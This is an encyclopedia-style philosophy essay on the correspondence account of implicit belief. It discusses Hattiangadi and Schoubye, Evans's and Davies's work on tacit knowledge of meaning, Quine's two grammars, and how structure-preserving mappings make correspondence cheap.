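# Implicit belief as internal representation: correspondence accounts of mental content

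## What is an implicit belief, and what is the correspondence account of it?

An implicit belief is a belief that shows in what a person does, although the person may be unable to state it. For example, practised typists hit the right keys without looking, yet many cannot say which letter is to the left of J without wiggling their fingers in the air. The typist seems to have the keyboard layout stored somehow, and the philosophical question is what it means to have it stored.

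One answer, the correspondence account, holds that something inside the typist stands for each key, and that features of these inner items vary with features of the keys, much as the marks on a map vary with the ground. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) state the account in a few lines of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, while arguing for the conclusion in the title. They draw on older work by Tyler Burge on maps and pictures, and by Gareth Evans and Martin Davies on what speakers know about their language without being able to say it.

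### Belief, content and vehicle

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case, such as that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe that the mug is there without thinking about it. What the person takes to be the case is the belief's content, which most philosophers hold is a proposition, the thing that "snow is white" and its German translation "Schnee ist weiss" both express. On this view, belief is one of several attitudes that people can take to the same proposition. One passenger may hope that the train will be late, another may fear it, and a third may believe it.

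A representation's content is distinct from its vehicle, the physical item that carries it. A pencilled note on the fridge that reads "Plumber comes Tuesday" has the same content as a reminder in a phone's calendar that the plumber comes on Tuesday, but the vehicle is graphite on paper in one case and electric charge in a chip in the other. Steam can smudge the note without affecting whether the plumber is coming, and if the plumber cancels, the content becomes false even though the marks on the paper stay the same.

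Cognitive psychologists think of the brain in the same way. Drayson explains in *The psychology of implicit knowledge* that, on their view, a vehicle might be a symbol, a pattern of activation or a probability distribution, realised by a physical pattern of neural activity. Vehicles also have properties unrelated to meaning, and Drayson points out in *The fragmented mind* that these properties allow a vehicle to drive a computation. A vehicle with content is a representation, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

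Most philosophers of mind accept some version of the idea that a central case of believing involves having a representation with the right content in one's head. They disagree about the format of these representations. Jerry Fodor argued that they are sentences in an inner language of thought, while others think that at least some are more like maps. The correspondence account is a version of the map view.

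### What "implicit" can mean

The word "implicit" has no settled use. Thompson (2023) devotes the whole opening part of *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Implicit Cognition* to distinguishing implicitness from related concepts. At least five uses matter here, and an argument that switches between them quickly goes wrong.

"Implicit" often means hard to put into words. Drayson defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that a person can introspect and state, and implicit knowledge as the rest, with riding a bicycle as a stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes memory experiments in which people memorise word pairs such as bird/truck and two weeks later cannot consciously recall most of them. If they relearn the forgotten pairs more easily than they first learned them, they have retained something they cannot report. Social psychologists use the word in a related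 way, for attitudes (often racist or sexist ones) that conflict with what a person sincerely endorses. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, "implicit" in that literature describes the test, such as a measure of reaction times, and does not specify how the mind represents the attitude.

A belief can also be implicit when a person hasn't stored it but can quickly infer it from something they have stored. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets believes, in this sense, that there are fewer than 43. Many writers call such beliefs tacit.

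Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, drops the requirement of quickness. In the tradition that began with *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984), an agent implicitly believes whatever follows logically from what it believes. Someone who accepts Euclid's axioms thereby implicitly believes every theorem of Euclidean geometry, including those that no one will ever prove. This would be absurd as psychology, but it is useful to logicians, whose standard models treat agents as believing all the consequences of their beliefs. Distinguishing implicit from explicit belief lets them limit that assumption to implicit belief.

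Information can also be built into the way a system runs. Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program whose designer's rival complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of code and no entry in memory had that content. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, analyses this example and adds clearer ones. One is a machine for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, because it could not have reached that step otherwise, but it need not keep any record of the fact. Cummins refuses to call this belief, because a program that merely executes a rule for moving the queen early no more believes the rule than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial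 Intelligence*, takes a similar case from Dennett, a pocket calculator whose circuits conform to the rules of arithmetic without looking any of them up. Dennett called such information "tacit", but other authors use that word for quickly derivable beliefs, so the label is not a reliable guide to an author's meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use "implicit" in another way. They describe implicit attitudes as encoding information non-conceptually, lacking propositional contents and perhaps being impossible to express in language, but still showing in behaviour. "Non-conceptually" means that the believer doesn't need the concepts that someone else would need to state the belief. For example, a child can be fully competent with a word without having the concept of a linguistic convention.

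The correspondence account concerns this last sense. This sense overlaps with being hard to put into words but is very different from the other three. When a belief is only derivable or logically implied, or when information is built into a procedure, no inner item has that content. On the correspondence account, one or more inner items do have the content, but the believer cannot read it from them. Steiner writes in *Mental Explicitness* that representations in a system are not necessarily representations for the system. The typist's brain may explicitly represent the position of each key, for example, while the layout remains implicit for the typist.

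Many philosophers reserve "implicit" for beliefs that have no stored representation of their own. By that standard, the beliefs the correspondence account describes would be explicit. The difference is only terminological, but readers who move between the two literatures can easily confuse the two senses.

### The two claims

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's formulation, an implicit belief encodes information about some target system by containing inner units that correspond to the entities in that system, and whose properties "systematically correlate" with the properties of those entities. That is two claims in one sentence:

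- Units correspond to entities. There is a mapping $f$ that takes each inner unit $u$ to a thing $f(u)$ in the target system.
- Properties of the units correlate with properties of the entities. For some property $P$ of units and some property $Q$ of things, whether $u$ has $P$ varies systematically with whether $f(u)$ has $Q$.

A seating plan for a wedding dinner shows how these claims fit together. The caterer pins a card for each guest to a board, in the place where that guest will sit, and adds a green dot for vegetarians. Each card corresponds to a guest, as the claim about entities requires. The card's position on the board corresponds to the guest's place at the table, and having a dot corresponds to not eating meat. Other properties of the cards, such as their weight, don't correspond to anything, and the account doesn't require them to.

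If someone takes the cards down and puts them in a drawer, each card still belongs to one guest and the dots still mark the vegetarians, but a card's place in the pile no longer matches where anyone sits. So the correspondence between cards and guests can survive when the correlation between card positions and seats is lost. The correlation can't survive without the correspondence, because it depends on which card is paired with which guest. If someone shuffles the names among the cards while they are on the board, the board looks as orderly as before, but its pattern no longer matches who sits where.

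Inner units need not look like their targets to correspond to them. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, gives the example of a group of neurons that fires faster the louder a sound is. The neurons don't get louder themselves, but the ordering of their firing rates matches the ordering of volumes, which is enough for this kind of correspondence.

"Correlate" is ambiguous, though. It might mean a pattern across units at one time, as when the cards with dots belong to the vegetarians. It might also mean that a unit changes when its entity changes, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Once the caterer has sent the plan to the printer, the plan keeps the pattern across units but no longer changes with the guests, so a guest who gives up meat the night before gets no dot. The formulation is compatible with both readings, which lead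 to rather different theories of content.

If beliefs are stored like a seating chart, moving one card updates many beliefs about who sits beside whom, with no inference needed, whereas a list of sentences would need correcting line by line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of maps as a model of belief, but notes that maps are bad at leaving things open. The sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open how many there are and exactly where, which a map cannot easily do. It is also hard to see how a single map could hold the inconsistent beliefs that people have.

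Philosophers disagree about whether maps have propositional contents. Camp (2018), in *Why maps are not propositional*, argues that propositions have a distinctive structure, which is recursive among other things, and that there is little positive evidence of this structure in maps. Other philosophers and logicians analyse maps in propositional terms. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need something like Camp's view to hold that implicit beliefs lack propositional content. The two claims do not mention propositions and would not be refuted if Camp were wrong.

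They themselves apply the account to the meanings of words. Sita, their imaginary English speaker, understands both senses of "bat". They treat it as two words that happen to sound and look alike, and credit Sita with two concepts, one for the flying mammal and one for the sports equipment. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in the one-to-one match between concepts and expressions, and in how the concepts model what the expressions contribute to the truth or falsity of sentences.

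On this account, implicit attitudes are non-conceptual and yet built out of concepts, which seems inconsistent. The charitable reading is probably that Sita needs the concept of a bat but not the concepts of a word or of meaning, which she would need to state a belief about the word "bat".

A second, deeper complication is that Sita's concept corresponds to an English word but is a concept of an animal. Its correspondence with the word therefore cannot make it a concept of bats, and the example assumes that it is one without explaining why.

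### Correspondence and truth

The correspondence account of implicit belief explains how an inner state comes to have content. It is different from the correspondence theory of truth, which takes beliefs that already have content and says they are true when they correspond to the facts. A philosopher could accept that theory and still think that content comes from something else, such as social practice. An inner state can also have content and be wrong. When a London typist uses a French keyboard, where A and Q have traded places, her inner layout still has content, but it doesn't fit the keyboard. Such errors are a problem for the correspondence account, because if an inner state gets its content by matching something, a mismatch might leave it with different content, or none, when it should count as a mistake.

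### What the account has to explain

The account must first explain why the units have the content they have. This is easy for the caterer's board, because each card has a name on it and the caterer meant it for that guest, but neurons have no such labels. If the cards were blank, their arrangement alone would not determine which guests they represented, because the same arrangement would serve equally well for another dinner at a table of the same shape.

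A correspondence account must also explain why having such units amounts to believing. The board serves as an instruction to the waiters in the afternoon and as a record in the couple's album a year later. If a cousin had made it for a dinner that nobody planned to hold, it would be neither, even with the cards in the same places. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede in a footnote that the systems behind implicit attitudes have both directive and descriptive roles, and they suppose that theorists can separate the two in thought. They may be right, but the distinction has to come from how the system uses the units, because correspondence doesn't supply it.

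Cummins holds that a representation counts as a belief only if it is available as a premise in reasoning and can be assessed against evidence. The typist's representation of the keyboard layout guides the fingers very well but is hardly available as a premise for anything. Either implicit belief has weaker conditions, or the typist has something that falls short of belief. There is also a question of whose content it is, since the typist is the one who believes, while the units are parts of the typist. Drayson treats attributing contents to persons and attributing contents to their parts as two distinct ways of theorising about the mind.

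Dispositionalists, the main rivals of this approach, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel in certain ways, whatever is stored inside. If they are right, inner units might explain why the typist has those dispositions, but the belief would not consist in the units.

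## How can speakers know what words mean without being able to say how?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on the work of Evans and Davies, who wanted to explain how people understand sentences they have never met. Most English speakers have probably never come across "My dentist keeps a llama", yet they understand it at once because they know the words and how words combine in English. Few could say much about how words combine. Many philosophers have concluded that speakers know a theory of their language without being able to state it.

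Donald Davidson gave such theories their usual form. The axioms give the meanings of single words, and they entail theorems that give the truth conditions of whole sentences, which are the circumstances in which each sentence would be true. Speakers plausibly know the theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* discusses Ernest LePore's example in which Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run. Her running is hard to explain unless she knows what the sentence means. The claim that she also knows the axioms is harder to accept. A cyclist rounding a corner moves in accordance with equations that few cyclists know, and Cinderella might likewise understand English in accordance with axioms she doesn't know.

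### Quine's two grammars

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised this problem for grammar. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English, one from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin and the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike.

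Quine said that a rule fits behaviour when it describes the behaviour truly, as the law of falling bodies fits a dropped stone, and guides behaviour only when the person knows the rule and can state it. He imagined two grammars that define the same set of English sentences, and a group of boys learning English, half taught with one grammar and half with the other. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers, though neither guides them.

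Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that one of two equivalent grammars can be the right one because it is the one speakers have in mind. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what would make either answer correct.

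Quine allowed that there could be an answer. He suggested that speakers might be disposed to make or accept certain transformations of a sentence and not others. But the evidence had to go beyond which sentences speakers accept, because the two grammars agree on those.

### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans took up the same problem for meaning in 1981, using an invented language that Wright (1986) describes in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" applies to bald things, "Fa" means that John is bald.

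One theory of this language is simply a list, with an axiom for each of the 100 sentences. Another has 21 axioms: ten for what the names name, ten for what the predicates apply to, and a rule of combination:

$$\text{“}\Phi\alpha\text{” is true} \iff \text{the thing that } \alpha \text{ names satisfies } \Phi$$

Both theories yield the same 100 theorems, so both fit anyone who understands the language.

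Evans proposed that to know an axiom tacitly is to have a certain disposition. A speaker U tacitly knows that a names John if and only if U has a disposition of this form:

> For any predicate Φ and any property ψ, if U tacitly knows that Φ applies to just the things that are ψ, and U hears "Φa", then U will take the utterance to be true exactly when John is ψ.

The definition for predicates runs the other way, from tacit knowledge of names to judgements about sentences.

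This does not yet distinguish the theories, because someone who had memorised the list would make all the same judgements. Evans therefore required dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning underlying states that cause the judgements. A speaker has 100 such states if the list describes her correctly, but only 20 if the word-by-word theory does. In the second case, two states help to explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain her reactions to ten sentences.

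Those are different claims about the speaker, and evidence can count for or against them. Ten of the hundred sentences, each pairing a different name with a different predicate, contain all twenty words. A newcomer who can tell names from predicates might learn only those ten and then understand the other ninety. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence could not do that.

The sentences a speaker forgets are also evidence of how she knows the language. A speaker with one state per word who forgets the name a will lose all ten sentences containing it (Fa, Ga, Ha and so on) and keep the other ninety. If she then forgets F as well, she will have lost nineteen in total. Someone who had learned the sentences one at a time would more likely lose scattered sentences. This is the kind of evidence Quine asked for, since two speakers who accept exactly the same sentences could still differ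 in which ones they would lose together.

### Wright's objections and Davies's mirror condition

Wright agrees that such data would be highly significant, but doubts that they favour a theory of what words mean. A defender of the list could keep its 100 axioms and add that a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. The list and this causal claim would together cover everything that Evans's evidence shows, without any axiom about what *a* names.

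Wright also noticed that the word-by-word theory has 21 axioms, but Evans credits the speaker with only 20 states. The extra axiom is the rule for combining names and predicates. Anyone who has the dispositions for names and predicates already understands what it means to combine them, so no further state corresponds to this rule. But without it, the theory yields no theorems about sentences.

Wright also complains that Evans defines knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. He compares this to explaining a metal's ductility by how it behaves when it has some other property, and then explaining that property by how ductile metals behave. He concedes that understanding a name and understanding a predicate do depend on each other in this way, so his complaint is only that Evans has not fully specified the dispositions. This seems less serious than the other two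 complaints.

Davies defended Evans's approach in papers from 1987 and 1989 and made its central idea more precise. He required the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. When the theory uses one axiom to derive several theorems, a single causal state must help explain how the speaker understands all the corresponding sentences.

Davies also answered the problem of the extra axiom, as Tim Thornton explains in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A third theory could have only 20 axioms, with the axiom for each predicate including how to combine it with a name. It would yield the same theorems as the theory with 21, but the two differ in how speakers would revise what they know. A speaker might hear a few sentences containing F and conclude that putting a predicate next to a name now means that the thing used to be so, and that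 "Fa" therefore means that John used to be bald. She will reinterpret all 100 sentences if one state handles combination for the whole language, but only the ten that contain F if each predicate has its own instructions for combining.

Revision can also distinguish speakers whose patterns of memory loss are the same. Davies imagined a speaker who has only memorized the list of 100 theorems, which are stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, a whole row or column dies. She then loses the same sentences as if she had forgotten a name or a predicate, although she has no state that concerns either. The nutrient supply produces the right pattern of loss but is not sensitive to the information in the cells. Correcting the entry in one cell would leave the others unchanged, which would reveal that she has no such state.

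Thornton wonders whether someone could explain revision in a similar way, though the explanation would have to be more elaborate. Suppose a speaker learns that "a" names Harry and changes "John is bald" to "Harry is bald" in one cell. To make the matching correction along the row, the wiring would have to change "John is happy" to "Harry is happy", replacing the part about John and leaving the rest alone. A system that can do this is much closer to what Davies had in mind than a nutrient pipe is.

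But a program that replaces one string of letters with another can do it too, and nothing in such a program has to be about John. Thornton also reports another, similar worry of Wright's, that the mirrored structure may show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words. Alexander Miller replied that if a theory must yield the meanings of sentences to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. That answers the charge that the theory isn't semantic, but it doesn't show that the state inside the speaker is about John.

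Evans denied that these states are beliefs, because they serve only speaking and understanding and are cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. Thornton goes further and says that they are not knowledge of any kind. But Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, treats a speaker's implicit knowledge of words as a genuine attitude to a proposition, and Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that it is accessible to the speaker's reasoning. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Evans and Davies in support of an account of implicit *belief*, they therefore adopt the structure without adopting Evans's view that the states with that structure are not beliefs.

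### Sita's concepts

If concepts match expressions one-to-one, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, a speaker of Evans's language would have twenty concepts, including a concept of John for a and a concept of baldness for F. No concept would correspond to the rule of combination, since no word expresses it. Presumably the speaker's ability to combine concepts into thoughts takes the place of such a concept.

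The concepts also determine what a speaker says. Suppose that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, the concept behind her words determines what she said, even though any sensible listener would take "bat" to mean a cricket bat.

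This is a plausible explanation of how Sita can know what "bat" means without being able to say how she knows. Whether it works as an account of implicit belief depends on how one counts words, where concepts get their content, and whether the evidence requires positing separate inner units.

### Counting words

Sita's two concepts match her words one-to-one only if "bat" counts as two words, even though the two are spelled and pronounced the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that this is the standard way to count ambiguous forms, and dictionaries do usually give the two meanings separate entries. But they are then counting expressions partly by meaning, and they use the match between concepts and expressions to explain what it is for a speaker to have beliefs about meaning.

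The explanation need not be circular for a single speaker. English had two words "bat" before Sita was born, and whether she has a concept for each is a further fact about her. A child who has seen the animal at a zoo but never watched cricket might have only one. The circularity appears when we ask why English has two words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this is a matter of convention, and they hold that expressions cannot have standing meanings without speakers' attitudes. Across the whole community, then, the number of words depends on speakers' beliefs, which in turn depend on a match with the words.

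Related meanings make the one-to-one claim about words and concepts harder to defend. The meanings of "mouth" for a river and for a face are connected, so "mouth" counts as one word by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own test. If a speaker has a concept for each meaning, two concepts correspond to one word. Counting "mouth" as two words because there are two concepts would make the claim impossible to falsify. Synonyms raise the opposite problem, since "sofa" and "couch" are two words, but it isn't obvious that everyone who uses both has two concepts.

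Evans's evidence offers a solution. If illness could take away Sita's use of "bat" for the animal but leave her talk of cricket intact, we would have reason to credit her with two states without first deciding how many words English has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could then give up the one-to-one claim without losing much, because their general account needs only a mapping from inner units to things, and a mapping can send two units to the same word.

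One kind of use still doesn't fit. Sita might overhear someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeat the remark without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the first speaker's intentions determine what Sita has reported. She uses the word competently, but neither of her concepts determines what it means. They think such cases are rare, which may be true of "bat", but people often repeat words they only half understand.

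### Where the concepts get their content

A more serious objection is that the account presupposes what it should explain. If Sita already has a concept of flying mammals, matching it with a word would plausibly amount to knowing what the word means, but the match doesn't give the concept its content.

A small change to the word-by-word theory shows that Davies's condition cannot fill the gap. In the new version, a names Harry and b names John, the reverse of before. To compensate, F applies to a person exactly when that person's counterpart under the swap is bald. John and Harry are each other's counterparts, and everyone else is their own. "Fa" is then true if and only if Harry satisfies F, which he does if and only if John is bald. If the other nine predicates change in the same way, all 100 sentences keep their truth conditions. There are still 21 axioms, and each still contributes to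 the same theorems, so a speaker whose inner states mirror one theory mirrors the other equally well, even though a names John in one and Harry in the other.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this kind of reasoning against philosophers who think that "and" gets its meaning from its role in inference. An AND-gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same table of inputs and outputs can describe true and false sentences, bright and dim lights, or high and low voltages, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what it represents, if anything. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a system of concepts that models the semantic properties of words. The structure of that system alone doesn't determine that Sita's concept is about bats.

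Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer more of an explanation for names. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and believes it. Gödel proved it, and Lucy believes nothing else about Peano, but her belief is still about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this partly by the origin of her concept. She acquired it by reading that page, so she implicitly defers to the page's author. If she later named a pet aardvark "Peano", she would need a new concept with a different origin.

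That is a reasonable explanation of how Lucy can think about Peano, but it relies on the history of her concept. The correspondence between the concept and the name determines only which concept she expresses with which word. So the charge is right if the correspondence account is meant to explain how Sita's and Lucy's concepts come to be about anything, but wrong if the account is meant only to say what it is for someone who already has those concepts to know the words for them.

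### Whether the evidence calls for separate units

Wright saw no reason to expect twenty separate items in the speaker's head, even though Evans's evidence seems to call for one state per word. He compared speakers to homing pigeons. One could write a program that takes in what a pigeon senses at an unfamiliar place and works out which way it should fly, then ask how the pigeon's nervous system embodies that program. The brain states involved need not match the program's instructions one for one, and Wright says the same about a speaker's states and the axioms.

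Twenty words could be represented by twenty patterns of activity across the same group of neurons, much as artificial neural networks, including language models, often spread their representations over shared units. If such a speaker learns that "a" names Harry, she may change one pattern and thereby reinterpret every sentence containing "a". She would pass the test of revision, and she might pass the test of learning too. But the test of loss can give a different result, because damage to a few neurons would probably impair her understanding of many words slightly, whereas Evans's speaker would lose one word entirely.

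Davies's condition requires a common cause for the ten sentences that contain the word *a*. A pattern can be that cause if something distinguishes it from the patterns for the other words, and it can then count as an inner unit even though it has no location of its own. But a common cause is not necessarily a representation, because the supply that feeds a row of Davies's memory cells is also a common cause and represents nothing.

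The rule for combining a name with a predicate may not need a unit. Drayson reports that Jerry Fodor, who explained much else by inner sentences, thought our knowledge of basic rules of inference might be a feature of how the mind processes thoughts rather than something it represents. Knowledge of the combination rule could be similar. A speaker would then know the words by having units that correspond to them, and know how to combine them because of how her mind processes them.

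## What does it take for inner units to correspond to things?

If people know a language or a keyboard by having inner units that correspond to it, "correspond" must have a definite meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the phrase "systematically correlate", which could mean a statistical link across many occasions, a match between two patterns at one time, or a dependence of the units on the things they correspond to. Some versions of the requirement are so weak that a handful of gravel would correspond to the towns of Denmark.

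### Covarying, matching and depending

Vervet monkeys give one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats these calls as a classic case of correlation. In this statistical sense, a call correlates with a predator if the chance that the predator is nearby differs depending on whether a monkey gives the call. Mutual information measures how strong the link is:

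$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, which measures how uncertain $Y$ is, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. Suppose that eagles, leopards and snakes cause equally many alarms. A monkey that knows only that there is an alarm has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the predator. The call removes all of this uncertainty, and so carries 1.58 bits, if the callers never make mistakes, but it carries no information if they choose their calls at random.

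This calculation leaves out how the calls relate to one another. A map corresponds to a place through the relations among its marks rather than through probabilities across occasions. The dot for Leeds is nearer to the dot for York than to the dot for London, and the same is true of the cities.

Two things can covary without either depending on the other. The clocks on a church and on the bank opposite agree all day, but stopping one leaves the other running. A thermometer does depend on the temperature, since its column would have been shorter on a colder day. Dependence can also exist without any record of covariation. A smoke detector in a house that has never had a fire may have been silent for years, but smoke would set it off.

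Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of how Sita knows the word "bat" fits all of these readings. Hearing "bat" at the zoo makes her concept of the animal more likely to become active, which is covariation. Her concepts may also combine as the words do, with the concept of brownness modifying the concept of a bat, which is matching. If everyone around her began to call the animal a "flittermouse", she would eventually pair her concept with the new word, which is dependence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita's concepts "model" the semantic properties of words, which suggests matching, but they also say that implicit beliefs encode information, which many readers will interpret statistically.

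A theorist can also require more than one of these. Gross sets out conditions that the philosopher Ned Block places on the picture-like representations he finds in perception. Differences among the perceptual states must respond to differences in the environment and be sensitive to their size, and relations among the states must mirror relations among the environmental properties.

### Mappings that preserve structure

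Matching needs the most spelling out. Let $V$ be a relation among inner units and $H$ a relation among things. Shea defines a structural correspondence as a function $f$ that maps the units onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of units,

$$V(u_i, u_j) \iff H(f(u_i), f(u_j))$$

"Onto" means that every thing in question has at least one unit corresponding to it. If every thing has exactly one, the mapping is an isomorphism. A homomorphism lets several units correspond to the same thing. An example would be a subway map that shows one station as two circles because two lines stop there. Tyler Burge isn't fully convinced by such examples, since the two circles usually mark different positions within the station. He takes one-to-one mappings to be the paradigm but doesn't insist on them.

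Suppose four towns lie along a straight road, and four neurons in someone's head each fire at a steady rate.

| Neuron | Spikes per second | Town | Kilometres from the western end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 10 | A | 0 |
| $u_2$ | 15 | B | 10 |
| $u_3$ | 25 | C | 30 |
| $u_4$ | 45 | D | 70 |

"Fires more slowly than" among the neurons matches "is west of" among the towns. For instance, $u_2$ fires more slowly than $u_4$, and B is west of D. Distances match as well. If $r$ is a neuron's firing rate and $d$ is the distance between two towns, then for every pair

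$$|r(u_i) - r(u_j)| = 0.5 \times d(f(u_i), f(u_j))$$

The two relations differ in kind, as they do with the neurons that fire faster for louder sounds, but the definition requires only that they hold for corresponding pairs.

Of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair four neurons with four towns, only the pairing in the table makes slower firing correspond to being further west. A weaker requirement is that whenever one neuron's rate lies between two others, its town lies between their towns. The reversed pairing, with $u_4$ for A and $u_1$ for D, also meets this requirement, so 2 of the 24 pass. But the reversed pairing gets the distances wrong. It matches the largest gap between neighbouring rates, 20 spikes per second, with the 10 kilometres from A to B, and the smallest gap, 5 spikes per second, with the 40 kilometres from C to D. Only the pairing in the table preserves the ratios of the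 distances. If the towns and the rates had both been evenly spaced, the reversed pairing would have preserved the ratios too, and we could not have told from the structure which end of the road was which.

Neurons are noisy, so we can't expect an exact match. Suppose that $u_4$ fires at 42 spikes per second instead of 45. The six gaps between rates still come in the same order as the six distances, but distances calculated from the rates would put D six kilometres too close to each of the other towns. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the distances from D to A and to B would pass, but the distance from D to C would fail. The mathematics doesn't determine which tolerance is right, or whether $u_4$ now misrepresents D or correctly represents a spot six kilometres short of it. The second question is a version of the problem of error.

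Inner states can preserve order even when they badly distort ratios. Gross describes the hypothesis that perception stretches some parts of the range of colours and squashes others, so that two hues on either side of a boundary look more different than two hues equally far apart on the same side. Whether people perceive colour this way is unsettled, but if they do, their inner states still preserve the order of the colours.

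The units in a structural correspondence may also be states that a single item takes on at different times. A thermometer has one column of mercury, whose possible heights match the possible temperatures. Gross reports an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which the firing rate of some neurons represents how long something lasts. A long duration has shorter ones as parts, but a rate of 50 spikes per second doesn't have a rate of 17 as a part. A map, unlike a firing rate, does have parts. Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, gives a minimal version of the principle that many philosophers use to define picture-like representation, on which parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing, and relations among the representation's parts stand for relations among the thing's parts.

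The difference matters because a set of states can have structure that no single state has. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* (2025) gives the example of a digital thermometer. Its possible readings preserve the order of temperatures, but that doesn't make any one reading picture-like. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe units that correspond to the entities in a system, which sounds more like the parts of a map than the successive states of a thermometer.

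### Reasoning with a stand-in

The philosopher Chris Swoyer (1991) argues in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* that a structural representation shares a structure with what it represents, so people can draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about the representation. Someone who knew the four neurons' rates and the scale could work out that B and D are 60 kilometres apart, because their rates differ by 30, without measuring that stretch of road. The four rates yield all six distances, and ten rates would yield 45.

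A match of this kind also extends to new cases. *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* (Greenberg, 2022) gives a simple example, in which one person uses a dial with five settings, from 0° to 180°, to tell another how many gallons of water are in a tank. In one system, the number of gallons is the angle divided by 45. In the other, the two people have paired the same five angles with the same five amounts at random. Someone who has learned that 0° means an empty tank and 45° means one gallon can work out what 90° means in the first system, but would have to be told in the second. Greenberg calls a relation like the one in the first system a natural dependency. This relation between sign and content is mathematical rather than causal, since the water doesn't move the dial.

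Greenberg calls representations that work by natural dependencies iconic, and those that work by arbitrary pairings symbolic. A single representation can be both. In a seating chart, one of Greenberg's examples, the names are symbolic but their arrangement is iconic. The correspondence account allows for the same mixture. Units could be paired with things as arbitrarily as names are, while the relations among the units match the relations among the things.

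Burge uses "iconic" for a similar family that includes maps, realistic pictures, musical notation, bar graphs and abacuses. He thinks perception is its most basic member. The mapping in each case must be natural and systematic, but Burge stresses that natural mappings are not in themselves representational. He compares them to what Paul Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which certain spots mean measles.

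### Why correspondence is cheap

Under Shea's definition of structural correspondence, the relation among the neurons can be any relation, not just a difference in firing rate. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Four neurons form 16 ordered pairs, counting each neuron paired with itself, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible relations among them.

Take one of the bad pairings, with $u_3$ for A, $u_4$ for B, $u_1$ for C and $u_2$ for D. Now let $V$ be the relation that holds of just these pairs:

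$$(u_3,u_4),\ (u_3,u_1),\ (u_3,u_2),\ (u_4,u_1),\ (u_4,u_2),\ (u_1,u_2)$$

$V$ matches "is west of" perfectly. The same method works for each of the other 23 pairings, and it would work equally well for Jupiter's four largest moons in order of size or the members of a string quartet in order of age. Shea uses the example of a troop of macaques. However someone pairs a set of items with the monkeys, some relation among the items corresponds to dominance among the monkeys. A handful of gravel can therefore correspond to the towns of Denmark, as long as there are enough stones.

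The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, not its intrinsic character. Newman argued, and Russell conceded, that if we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among physical things, then we know nothing about them except how many there are.

Properties are as easy to find as relations. If any set of cards counts as a property, the caterer's board doesn't need green dots, because some of the cards already have the property of belonging to a vegetarian, which correlates perfectly with not eating meat. "Systematically" has to exclude such cases, or Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second claim adds nothing to their first.

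Still, nobody could use $V$ for the kind of reasoning Swoyer describes. To determine whether $V$ holds between $u_4$ and $u_2$, we would have to find out which towns they stand for and check which is further west, and by then we would have nothing left to learn from $V$. A difference in firing rate, by contrast, can be measured without knowing where the towns are.

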